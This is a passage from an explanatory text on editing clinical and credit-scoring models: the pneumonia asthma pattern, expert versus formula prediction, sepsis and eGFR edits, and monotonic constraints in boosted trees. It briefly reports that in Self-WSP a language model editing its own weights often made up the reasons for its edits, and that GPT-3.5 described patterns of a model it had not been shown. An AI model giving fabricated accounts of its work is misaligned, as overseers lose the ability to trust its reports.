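Preparing a model for review can reduce its accuracy. To keep the number of curves manageable, the researchers cut the features from 714 to 34 and kept only 34 two-feature maps. The smaller model's AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for an additive model using all the features. Some of its curves still made little sense alone, because it included both a patient's total score on a coma scale and the separate scores that make up the total. A reviewer had to read several curves together to see the effect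 of one symptom.

### When experts explain themselves

Asking experts for reasons helps others check their advice, but the reasons may not describe how the experts judge. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, give the same scores as each expert.

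Researchers used a method that makes targeted changes to a model's weights. When they gave the model only an expert's professional background and some scored examples, it matched between 20% and 39% of that expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's own scoring criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points. When they also added explanations of particular scores, the match for seven experts was still lower than with only the background and scored examples.

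The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They may also have been rationalizing, because they wrote down their criteria after the original scoring. Or they may have described their criteria well and the model used them badly. Concrete cases were more useful than the written criteria. A single scored example raised average accuracy from 16% to 22%. A developer can therefore ask experts to judge a few invented patients as well as state general rules, and check whether the judgements contradict the rules.

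Experts also change their minds. Lin and colleagues asked them to score some proposals again about three months later, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the number of proposals may have been very small. Still, repeating a few questions after some weeks is an easy way to check whether an expert's answer is stable enough to build into a model.

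The model had the most trouble imitating judgements that depended on outside knowledge or values. It matched 36% of the business proposals' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. These results apply less directly to pneumonia, because whether a factor raises or lowers a medical risk is a more factual question than how innovative an idea is. They apply more directly to panels of clinicians who rate a chatbot's answers for qualities such as helpfulness.

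### The case against deferring to experts

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas for about a century, and the experts have usually done worse. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each man had. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in 1954, there were about 20 such studies, and the formulas had done at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them.

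Grove and Meehl found 136 studies comparing expert judgement with a formula, covering medical diagnosis, job performance and bankruptcy, among other subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in the remaining 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues reported the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

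Even crude formulas can predict outcomes better than experts do. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared two ways of predicting how teachers would rate psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's opinions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure comes from just 23 students, but it fits the general pattern.

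A related worry is that experts approve of models that agree with them. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained a rule learner to detect early dementia from memory tests. Some of its rules treated wrong answers as signs of health. One classed certain patients as normal if they did not know the date or the name of a nearby street. Monotonicity constraints removed such conditions and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.7% compared with 90.6% without them.

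Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to use various sets of rules. The first, who had worked on the project for a year and knew that it aimed to produce understandable rules, gave the constrained rules an average of 5.56 and the unconstrained rules 3.25. The second, who had no connection with the project, gave them 2.38 and 0.25 respectively. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), by the same researchers, added a second medical problem and reported a similar preference, again with no loss of accuracy.

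The neurologists' preference may be sensible, since a doctor has good reason to distrust a rule that treats confusion as a sign of health. But they would show the same preference if their beliefs were wrong. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every constraint, so that greater age counted as evidence against dementia, accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, to 88.1%. A developer who had already agreed to accept a somewhat lower score might not notice that the advice was bad.

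### What experts can still contribute

Dawes blamed the experts' poor record on how people combine facts. He argued that people are bad at this but good at choosing which facts matter and knowing in which direction each one points, which leaves experts an important job. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then judged its overall severity. Their overall judgements had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had rated did predict survival. Similarly, *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) points out that some expertise has already gone into choosing the variables in simple formulas.

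With a monotonicity constraint, experts roughly supply the direction of an effect and the data determine its size. Doctors lack the skill to say exactly how many points asthma should add to a risk score. They need less of that skill to decide that the asthma term should be removed or prevented from lowering the risk.

The case against experts also has a gap. The studies that Grove and Meehl collected scored experts and formulas on how well they predicted recorded outcomes. In the pneumonia project, that would mean predicting who dies under usual care, and a formula would probably do better. But the doctors noticed a cause missing from the model, and that insight would have counted as an error if scored against the old records.

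Grove and Meehl would demand more of the experts. Clinicians had objected that their job is to change outcomes as well as predict them, and the two psychologists answered that anyone who chooses a treatment is relying on a prediction of its effect. The pneumonia doctors' claim that asthmatics would die at home is such a prediction, and the doctors had no record of success with predictions of that kind. Grove and Meehl wrote that "clinical experience is only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes has a professional license. They do accept experience as a source of ideas to test, and they suggest that a clinic without a good formula could build one from its staff's pooled opinions using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others.

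Psychologists discuss the value of special knowledge as the "broken-leg problem". A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can make a better prediction. In practice, people find such exceptions too often. The University of Minnesota course notes *Personality Measurement Clinstix* summarize the research as finding that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula do worse. According to CogSci Summaries, a 1989 review by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that people sometimes beat formulas when they reason from an internally consistent theory.

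Both findings are reasons to make a written edit to the model rather than let each doctor overrule it at the bedside. An edit applies one stated theory to every patient, and other people can look for evidence against that theory. The doctors' account of asthma can be tested this way because, if it is right, the survival advantage will shrink or reverse wherever asthmatics receive ordinary care.

There is little direct evidence that experts are good at finding missing causes. Most of it comes from memorable cases like asthma, and people are less likely to retell the false alarms. A developer can measure a panel's skill by corrupting a few curves, mixing them with sound ones, and asking the experts to find the corrupted ones. If the panel rejects sound curves as often as corrupted ones, its objections are weak grounds for giving up accuracy.

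## Editing a clinical risk model

Once a panel has agreed that asthma must not lower a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, the developer has to choose a new value for the asthma term. In an additive model, the effect on any patient is easy to calculate. Suppose the term is −0.25 (an invented figure) and the baseline is −2.2, the log odds of a 10% risk. An asthmatic who is average in every other way has a score of −2.45, and the formula

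p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

converts this to a probability of death.

| Edit | Asthma term | Score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −2.45 | 8% |
| Delete the term | 0 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Reverse the term | +0.25 | −1.95 | 12.5% |

Deleting the asthma term adds 0.25 to every asthmatic's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.28, but the change in probability depends on how ill the patient is. One patient's predicted risk rises from 8% to 10%, and another's rises from 44% to 50%. If the hospital admits everyone above 9%, the first patient is admitted only because of the edit, while the second would have been admitted anyway.

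Caruana and colleagues center every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets a developer delete a whole term without shifting the average score. Raising only the asthmatics' score does shift the average, and the model will then predict more deaths than the old records contain. This is intended if prompt care kept those deaths down. The developer also has to check the two-feature terms that include asthma, because the pattern can survive there for some patients after the main term is deleted.

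### Changing part of a curve

For a feature such as age, an editor usually wants to change only part of the curve. The software typically stores the curve as a row of bins, each covering a range of values and holding one score. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a free program in which doctors and data scientists select some bins on screen and edit them. It also logs each edit. The main operations are:

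- delete, which sets the selected scores to zero
- shift, which moves them up or down
- interpolate, which draws a straight line from the first selected bin to the last
- level, which gives every selected bin the score of the leftmost or rightmost one, or their average
- force monotonicity, which changes the scores as little as possible so that they only rise or only fall.

The last operation uses isotonic regression. If bin k has score f_k and contains n_k patients, the program looks for new scores g_k that

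minimize Σ n_k (g_k − f_k)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ g_K.

A simple procedure solves this problem. Working from left to right, it replaces any two neighboring scores that are in the wrong order with their average, weighted by the number of patients in each bin, and then compares that average with the scores of earlier bins. For example, suppose three age bins have scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 and contain 100, 60 and 20 patients. The last two scores are in the wrong order, so both become (60 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.20) / 80 = 0.425.

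Caruana calls this "optimal" monotonicity. It is optimal in the sense that no other rising curve is closer to the original, but it isn't necessarily the safest. In the example, it raises the predicted risk of 20 patients but lowers that of 60 others. A doctor who worries mainly about missed cases might prefer to set the last two bins to 0.50. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a related method that also smooths out jumps caused by noise.

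### Why the suspect feature should stay in during training

Caruana advises keeping suspect features such as asthma in the training data, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it after seeing what it learned. If a feature is removed before training, other features correlated with it absorb its effect. One of the data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed, who worked in healthcare, instead removed features when experts thought their curves looked wrong.

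Wheezing, another feature in the pneumonia data, shows how this could happen. Suppose that in the full model wheezing adds 0.10 to the score and asthma subtracts 0.25. Suppose also that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the developer drops asthma and retrains, the weight on wheezing becomes roughly

0.10 + (−0.25) × (0.60 − 0.10) = −0.025.

When the model is trained without asthma, wheezing slightly lowers predicted risk, even for patients who wheeze for some other reason. Doctors reviewing the model would have no asthma curve to object to and might not notice such a small effect. If the developer instead trains the model with asthma included and then deletes the asthma term, wheezing still adds 0.10.

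The formula is exact for linear regression and only approximate for log odds. The advice works only if the records include the suspect feature and training assigns the effect to the right curve. If nearly every patient who wheezed had asthma, no one could tell from the data how to divide the effect between wheezing and asthma. Because the edit leaves the data unchanged, the pattern will come back whenever someone retrains the model.

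### Repairing a neural network

A neural network has no single asthma term to delete, because the effect of asthma can differ with every combination of other features. Caruana and colleagues listed several possible ways to repair the pneumonia project's networks. Removing the asthma feature would have let other features absorb its effect. Recording every asthmatic as having died would have stopped the network from treating asthma as protective, but the records would then have equated intensive care with death. Retraining without asthmatics would have meant extrapolating their risk from other patients.

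A developer can test such a repair by switching the asthma entry for each patient and checking whether the prediction changes, but this finds only patterns someone has thought to look for. Caruana believes the 1990s network had also learned the chest-pain and heart-disease patterns, which nobody noticed at the time. One compromise is a neural additive model, which Caruana helped develop. It uses a small network for each feature and adds their outputs, so each feature still has its own curve.

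### Eight decisions about a sepsis model

A doctor on Wang and colleagues' team had trained an additive model on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. It predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, using seven measurements and 83 keywords, such as "fever", from the stated reason for the visit. Its AUC was 0.865 on the 20% of the data held out for testing. The doctor edited three curves during a video call with three researchers. In the table, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure are differences from the normal value for the child's age.

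| Feature | What the curve showed | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A peak in risk near 96°F | Interpolate from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | A dip at 103–104°F | Level | Doctors may have waited to see whether fever drugs worked, so these children could look healthier than they were |
| Temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5°F | Force risk to rise | A child who falls into a dip might miss treatment |
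| Breathing rate | Falling risk below −21 | Level | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Fluctuations from 7 to 40 | Force risk to rise | Above the normal rate, faster breathing should only add risk |
| Blood pressure | Falling risk below −15 | Level at 0.38 | Very low readings suggest either sepsis or a faulty measurement, and a false alarm is safer than a missed case |
| Blood pressure | Fluctuations from 60 to 80 | Interpolate | No physiological explanation |
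| Blood pressure | A sudden rise above 95 | None | The readings are probably errors, and a false alarm is safer |

For breathing rate, isotonic regression kept a plateau that a straight line from 7 to 40 would have removed. The plateau runs from 8 to 28, a range common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need sepsis treatment.

Most of these edits remove suspected noise, but the dip at 103–104°F may be real and caused by how doctors treat fever. The blood pressure decisions also depend on a value judgement. Only 19 of the 5,000 children the doctor was looking at had readings below −20, and the doctor wanted the model to treat such outliers as high-risk. Wang and colleagues say they might edit in the other direction for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms much more harmful than missed cases.

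The doctor said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". That aim is reasonable, but forcing a curve to rise can lower the peaks beside each dip as well as fill in the dip. Wang and colleagues also describe the score at one point as the risk of dying from sepsis, but the data record whether a child received treatment. A dip therefore means that doctors treated fewer children at that temperature. Anyone who removes it because it looks dangerous is assuming that some of the untreated children needed treatment, or that they got it too late to be counted in the data.

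The paper gives no AUC for the edited sepsis model. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would use an adapted version and that they planned to monitor its performance. Their paper covers only the editing, so it provides no evidence about whether the changes helped any children.

### Editing the pneumonia model

The same team edited three patterns in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues had reported in 2015. They gave patients over 100 the same age score as slightly younger patients. The doctors accepted that people who live so long might have "good genes", but did not want to deny them care without strong evidence. The edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. Those patients came from the training data, so this is not a held-out result. The edit affected 28 patients, too few to prove much, and the model wrongly classified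 two of the survivors among them as deaths. Women were overrepresented among the 28 because they live longer.

The team also replaced the risk curve between ages 81 and 87 with a straight line to remove the jump at about 86. That jump might have led doctors to send slightly younger patients home. Caruana and colleagues had suggested retraining on other samples to see whether the jump was real, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. Finally, they deleted the asthma term. They call this conservative, since one could argue for raising asthmatics' risk above average, and say that further experiments are needed to decide.

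### Repairs proposed by language models

Reviewing dozens of curves takes experts a lot of time, and a language model could make a first pass. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the pneumonia curves one by one as lists of numbers. GPT-4 flagged impossible negative readings for albumin, a blood protein, and drops in risk at extremely high heart rates and at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Its output included two possible explanations for the creatinine drop, that there might be too few such patients or that they might have received more aggressive care. An editor would still have to find out which was right.

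GPT-4 also wrongly flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, although very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign. When the researchers asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the age term of 0.29 into a probability and answered 57.2%. This leaves out the baseline, although Lengerich and colleagues call the answer correct. With a baseline of −2.2, the risk is about 13%. Wang and colleagues may have made the same mistake when they reported a 4.89% jump in risk at age 86. In Lengerich and colleagues' version of the curve, the score rises from 0.29 just before the jump to 0.50 a few years after it. This raises the risk by 5.1 percentage points without the baseline, but by 2.6 with it.

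GPT-3.5 was asked about a pneumonia model it had not been shown, and it described and explained five surprising patterns, including a lower death rate among smokers. GPT-4, asked the same question, replied that it had no model to look at. Published papers discuss the pneumonia model, so a language model might also repeat the asthma pattern from memory instead of finding it in the model's curves.

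In the more recent *Self-WSP* (2026), a language model suggests edits to its own weights, and a separate program keeps those that raise the model's score on practice questions. The program kept 12% of the valid edits. When the list of places to edit was in order, 62% of the valid edits were to the first layer listed. The model often made up the reasons it gave, and the large gains came from a few lucky proposals.

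This experiment was not medical, but its selection method would work poorly for clinical repairs. It keeps only edits that raise the score, so it would reject the asthma edit, which should lower the score. The editor would have to rely on the stated reason for the edit instead, and the stated reasons were the least trustworthy part of the proposals.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended an edit to a formula used by laboratories across the country. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which they filter blood. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation was

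eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

Taking logarithms turns this into an additive model in which being Black adds about 0.15. The developers had included race because Black participants in earlier studies had higher average creatinine than others with the same measured GFR. Removing race therefore meant discarding a real pattern in the data.

Some hospitals simply deleted the race factor. That could cause large errors for some Black patients, as Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported from a study of 1,248 adults with kidney disease. The equation's developers also tried refitting it without race, which is the approach Caruana warns against. The other numbers changed to absorb part of the difference:

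eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.7, the estimate is 20.7 with the race factor. Deleting the factor lowers it to 17.9, while refitting the equation without it gives 19.1. For a man of the same age and creatinine who isn't Black, refitting raises the estimate from 17.9 to 19.1.

The developers tested each version on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, including 579 Black people. Errors are in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

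| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85% / 90% |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86% / 90% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87% / 87% |
| 2021, with a second blood test | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 91% / 91% |

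The refitted model underestimated values for Black patients by about as much as the original had overestimated them, and it overestimated values for everyone else by more than before. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6 and changed direction. Across all participants, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value fell from about 89% to 87%.

### The argument over accuracy

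The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including accuracy, consequences for care and patient-centeredness. It recommended that all US laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the dispute as a "duel over accuracy". Some critics thought removing race was an unscientific concession to racial justice advocates. Supporters of the change replied that dividing people into Black and non-Black was itself unscientific, because it ignored ancestry and social circumstances. They also objected that the overestimates delayed when patients could start building up waiting time for a transplant, which they can do once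 their GFR falls to about 20.

Underestimates of kidney function can also do harm, by leading doctors to diagnose kidney disease where there is none or to withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. The developers' projections imply that the refitted equation would classify about 600,000 more Black adults in the US as having chronic kidney disease, and about 3.2 million fewer adults who are not Black. Some of those 3.2 million might miss a diagnosis they needed.

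The defense of the asthma edit does not work here, because asthmatics' recorded death rate depended on the care they had received, whereas measured GFR is the quantity doctors want to know. Matching it less closely is a real loss, and supporters of the change have to justify it by its effect on care or by a duty not to use race.

Later research complicates the claim that race improves accuracy. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that, among adults in England with moderate kidney disease, the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. But removing the race factor from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black patients. A race correction estimated from US data may not suit Black patients in other countries.

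Much of the loss was avoidable. The second blood test in the table measures cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter out. Combining it with creatinine, without using race, put more estimates within 30% of measured GFR than the old equation had for both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled several studies and found that equations using both substances had the same average error, 1.8, in Black and other participants. The figure for Black participants is imprecise (95% confidence interval −6.1 to 2.6).

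### What happened to patients

The clearest effects have been on transplant waiting lists. In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, began requiring estimates calculated without race. From January 2023, hospitals also had to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. According to the transplant registry SRTR, a patient qualified for a correction if an old estimate had been above 20 with race but would have been 20 or lower without it. The 50-year-old man in the example would qualify.

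In a report on the policy's first two years, UNOS (2024) found that the share of kidney transplants going to Black patients had risen by 1.8 percentage points, and their chance of a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list by 3.2 points. Deaths on the list fell among Black patients, but also in every other group, so the policy may not be the reason.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, of whom 21,119 had their waiting times corrected by June 2025, HealthDay reports. The typical patient gained 1.7 years of waiting-time credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off. That pattern fits a one-time correction of past delays. It shows that people had lost time under the old equation, but not that the new one estimates GFR more accurately.

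Many patients did not benefit. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. A commentator in ConsultantLive says the gains did not reduce transplants for other groups, but that getting onto the list is still the main obstacle.

Effects on other care look smaller. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* examined 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found little change in who could take diabetes drugs or at what dose. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the old and new equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The new equation classified slightly more people of African ancestry as having kidney disease and left estimates of heart risk almost unchanged.

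Other parts of medicine are making similar edits, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still urging a nationwide switch to the new equation for medication decisions. Health systems have adopted it unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026), so the same blood sample from the 50-year-old man could give 20.7 in one health system and 19.1 in another.

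## Constraining a credit-scoring model

Lenders constrain their models partly because they have to explain refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the detailed rules under the act. Its *2019 Fair Lending Report* already had a section on how to give these reasons when a lender uses machine learning.

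### Why "your debt is too low" is a problem

To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender can identify which features most raised the applicant's predicted risk of default. These are usually things like missed payments or heavy debt. But an unconstrained model may rate people with no debt as riskier than people with a little, perhaps because many of them have never borrowed and so have no record of repaying. The true reason for refusing someone with no debt might then be "your debt is too low". A lender could hardly defend that reason, and an applicant who took it as advice would borrow more, but putting a different reason in the letter would be dishonest.

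A monotonicity constraint prevents the model from predicting lower risk as debt rises. This removes noise if the odd pattern came from a handful of applicants, but if people without debt really do default more often, it removes a real pattern, and the lender has to justify the lost accuracy by its duty to explain refusals. Adding a feature for the length of someone's credit history might work better than either constraining the model or leaving it unconstrained, because low debt would no longer have to serve as a stand-in for inexperience with credit.

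Experts may disagree on what to do. When Wang and colleagues tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, the participants disagreed about raising scores for people with little debt. Someone who wants to predict defaults and someone who has to write the refusal letters could reasonably make different choices.

A constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect, but a model made of hundreds of trees is still unreadable. The constraint also applies only when every other feature stays the same. If a lender constrains total debt but not monthly payments, the model can still favor people who owe more because of how it scores their monthly payments.

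### How boosted trees obey the rule

Boosted trees are a standard tool in credit scoring, and the three best-known free programs for building them are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The model starts by giving every borrower the same log odds of default, then adds small trees one at a time. Each tree sorts borrowers into groups, called leaves, by asking yes-or-no questions about their features, and adds a number to the log odds of everyone in a leaf. In XGBoost this number is

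leaf value = Σ(y − p) / (λ + Σ p(1 − p)),

where y is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and p is the model's current prediction for that borrower. The setting λ limits the corrections that small leaves can make. The value is positive if more borrowers in the leaf defaulted than the model had predicted.

Suppose XGBoost is building a tree for 1,000 borrowers who each have a predicted risk of 10%. λ is 1, and predicted risk may not fall as debt rises.

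1. It considers asking whether debt is below 5% of income. Of the 100 borrowers below that line, 16 defaulted, which gives a leaf value of +0.60. The other 900 get −0.07. The low-debt side has the higher value, so the program rejects this split, although it would fit the data better than no split.
2. It considers a line at 30% of income. Of the 700 borrowers below it, 56 defaulted, for a value of −0.22. Of the 300 above it, 44 defaulted, for a value of +0.50. This split obeys the rule, so the program can use it.
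3. It sets a bound halfway between the two values, at +0.14. Every later leaf on the low-debt side must stay at or below the bound, and every later leaf on the high-debt side must stay at or above it.
4. It splits the low-debt side by income. Of the 100 borrowers there with low incomes, 18 defaulted, which would give +0.80. The program cuts this to +0.14.

Without the bound, a low-income borrower would get +0.80 with debt at 29% of income but +0.50 with debt at 31%. Predicted risk would fall as debt rose, even though the tree's only split on debt had passed the check.

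In the example, the bound raises the predicted risk of the 100 low-income borrowers to only 11%, although 18% of them defaulted. Later trees can close some of this gap, for instance by splitting on income first. The bound can also be stricter than necessary, because the program sets it before building the high-debt side of the tree. If low-income borrowers with high debt had ended up at +0.90, a value of +0.80 for those with low debt would not have broken any rule.

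Each tree satisfies the monotonicity rule, so their sum does too. Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) describes LightGBM as also restricting splits and bounding leaf values. CatBoost builds symmetric trees, which use the same split at every node on a level, and adjusts their leaf values in each round to keep predictions in order.

### What the constraints cost

Koklev trained models with and without constraints on five public data sets, using all three programs. Each pair of models had the same training data, test data and range of settings to choose from. He defined the price of monotonicity as the percentage of its score that a model loses:

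price = 100% × (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

The performance loss is the percentage decrease in AUC or, for the Brier score, where lower is better, the percentage increase. An AUC that falls from 0.800 to 0.781 has dropped by about 2.4%. This figure understates the loss because random guessing already scores 0.5. The model has lost about 6% of its advantage over guessing.

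The table gives average prices across the three programs.

| Data set | Borrowers or firms | Constrained features | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
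| Lending Club (loans between individuals) | About 1,055,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

To measure uncertainty, Koklev used a paired bootstrap. He drew 1,000 test sets at random from the original, allowing the same borrower to appear more than once, and scored both models on each. The middle 95% of the differences between the two models' scores form a confidence interval. Scoring both models on the same borrowers cancels out much of the random variation in which borrowers are drawn.

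The change in AUC from adding constraints differed clearly from zero in 10 of the 15 combinations of data set and program. On the German data, CatBoost's AUC rose by 0.5% with constraints, but the test set had only 300 borrowers, and the interval ran from a 1.9% gain to a 0.8% loss. These intervals don't include random variation from training, because Koklev divided each data set into training and test data only once. He trained the Lending Club models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018, so the small loss in AUC held for later borrowers.

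The constraints reduced performance only slightly, partly because Koklev chose uncontroversial ones. He required a clear economic reason for each constraint, checked its direction against the training data, and left ambiguous features unconstrained. This is a sensible procedure for a lender, but it tends to screen out constraints that would overrule a strong pattern in the data. His results are therefore a poor guide to how much performance a model would lose if such a pattern were removed.

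The Polish data show that AUC can miss a large loss in performance. Fewer than 5% of the firms went bankrupt, and the constrained models were much worse at identifying them. Their area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare cases, fell by 14 to 16%. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for about 10,500 firms. Risk may also not rise or fall consistently with some financial ratios. A high ratio of debt to equity is normally a bad sign, but if losses push a firm's equity below zero, the ratio turns negative and a constrained model will treat the firm as safe.

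### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev also reversed every constraint, as Vallon and colleagues had done with their cancer model. A higher income, for example, could then only raise predicted risk. He did this only with XGBoost.

| Data set | AUC price, intended direction | AUC price, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
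| German consumer credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 2.3% | About 3.8% |
| Average | 0.9% | 8.6% |

For most of the data sets the gap is large, which is good evidence that the intended directions match the data. On the Polish data, however, reversing all 41 constraints lowered the score only 1.6 times as much as imposing them correctly. Koklev concludes that constraining a model on these data lowers the score substantially in either direction. But he also advises reconsidering any constraints that lower the score about as much as reversed ones do, and the Polish constraints come closest to that. Some of the 41 directions may be wrong. Reversing them all at once doesn't show which, so a lender with this result should remove the constraints one at a time and see which removals restore the score.

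### Who gains and who loses

As in the prostate cancer study, constraints can change individual predictions. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models on Lending Club data. The constraints moved predictions toward the average, lowering high risks and raising low ones. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model scored worse.

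*Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for a general audience by two of the same researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, reports that the borrowers whose predicted risk rose were often younger people with higher incomes. Accuracy fell in the second decimal place, which suggests a larger loss than Koklev found for the same lender, perhaps because the two studies used different features and constraints.

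Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit. But the effect depends on the lender's cutoff. Suppose the constraints move every predicted default risk a tenth of the way toward an average of 20%. An applicant at 26% moves to 25.4%, so a lender that refuses anyone above 25.5% will now approve them. Another applicant at 9.5% moves to about 10.6% and will now be refused by a lender with a 10% cutoff, despite being the safer of the two. Lending Club's repayment records also cover only people who received loans, so they can't show how the constraints would affect applicants it refused.

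Lenders may care more about returns than about AUC. Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas (2023), in *Cost of Explainability in AI*, estimate that using an explainable credit model lowers annual return by 15 to 20 basis points (0.15 to 0.20 percentage points), or $1.5 million to $2 million a year on $1 billion of loans. Their estimate compares explainable models with opaque ones, and constraining an opaque model could cost more or less.

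### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders may also give up accuracy to reduce unequal outcomes between groups. US law has long recognized disparate impact, in which a policy unintentionally harms a protected group disproportionately. A court asks whether the policy has this effect, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. For a credit model, the alternative is usually another version of the model, often a slightly less accurate one.

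The most detailed public example is Upstart, a US company whose model helps banks and investors make personal loans. The model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the model led to higher charges for people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this but then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

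Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and grouped them by graduates' earnings instead. It also adjusted the earnings figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) sets out the method. The monitor measured inequality in approvals with the adverse impact ratio:

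adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group.

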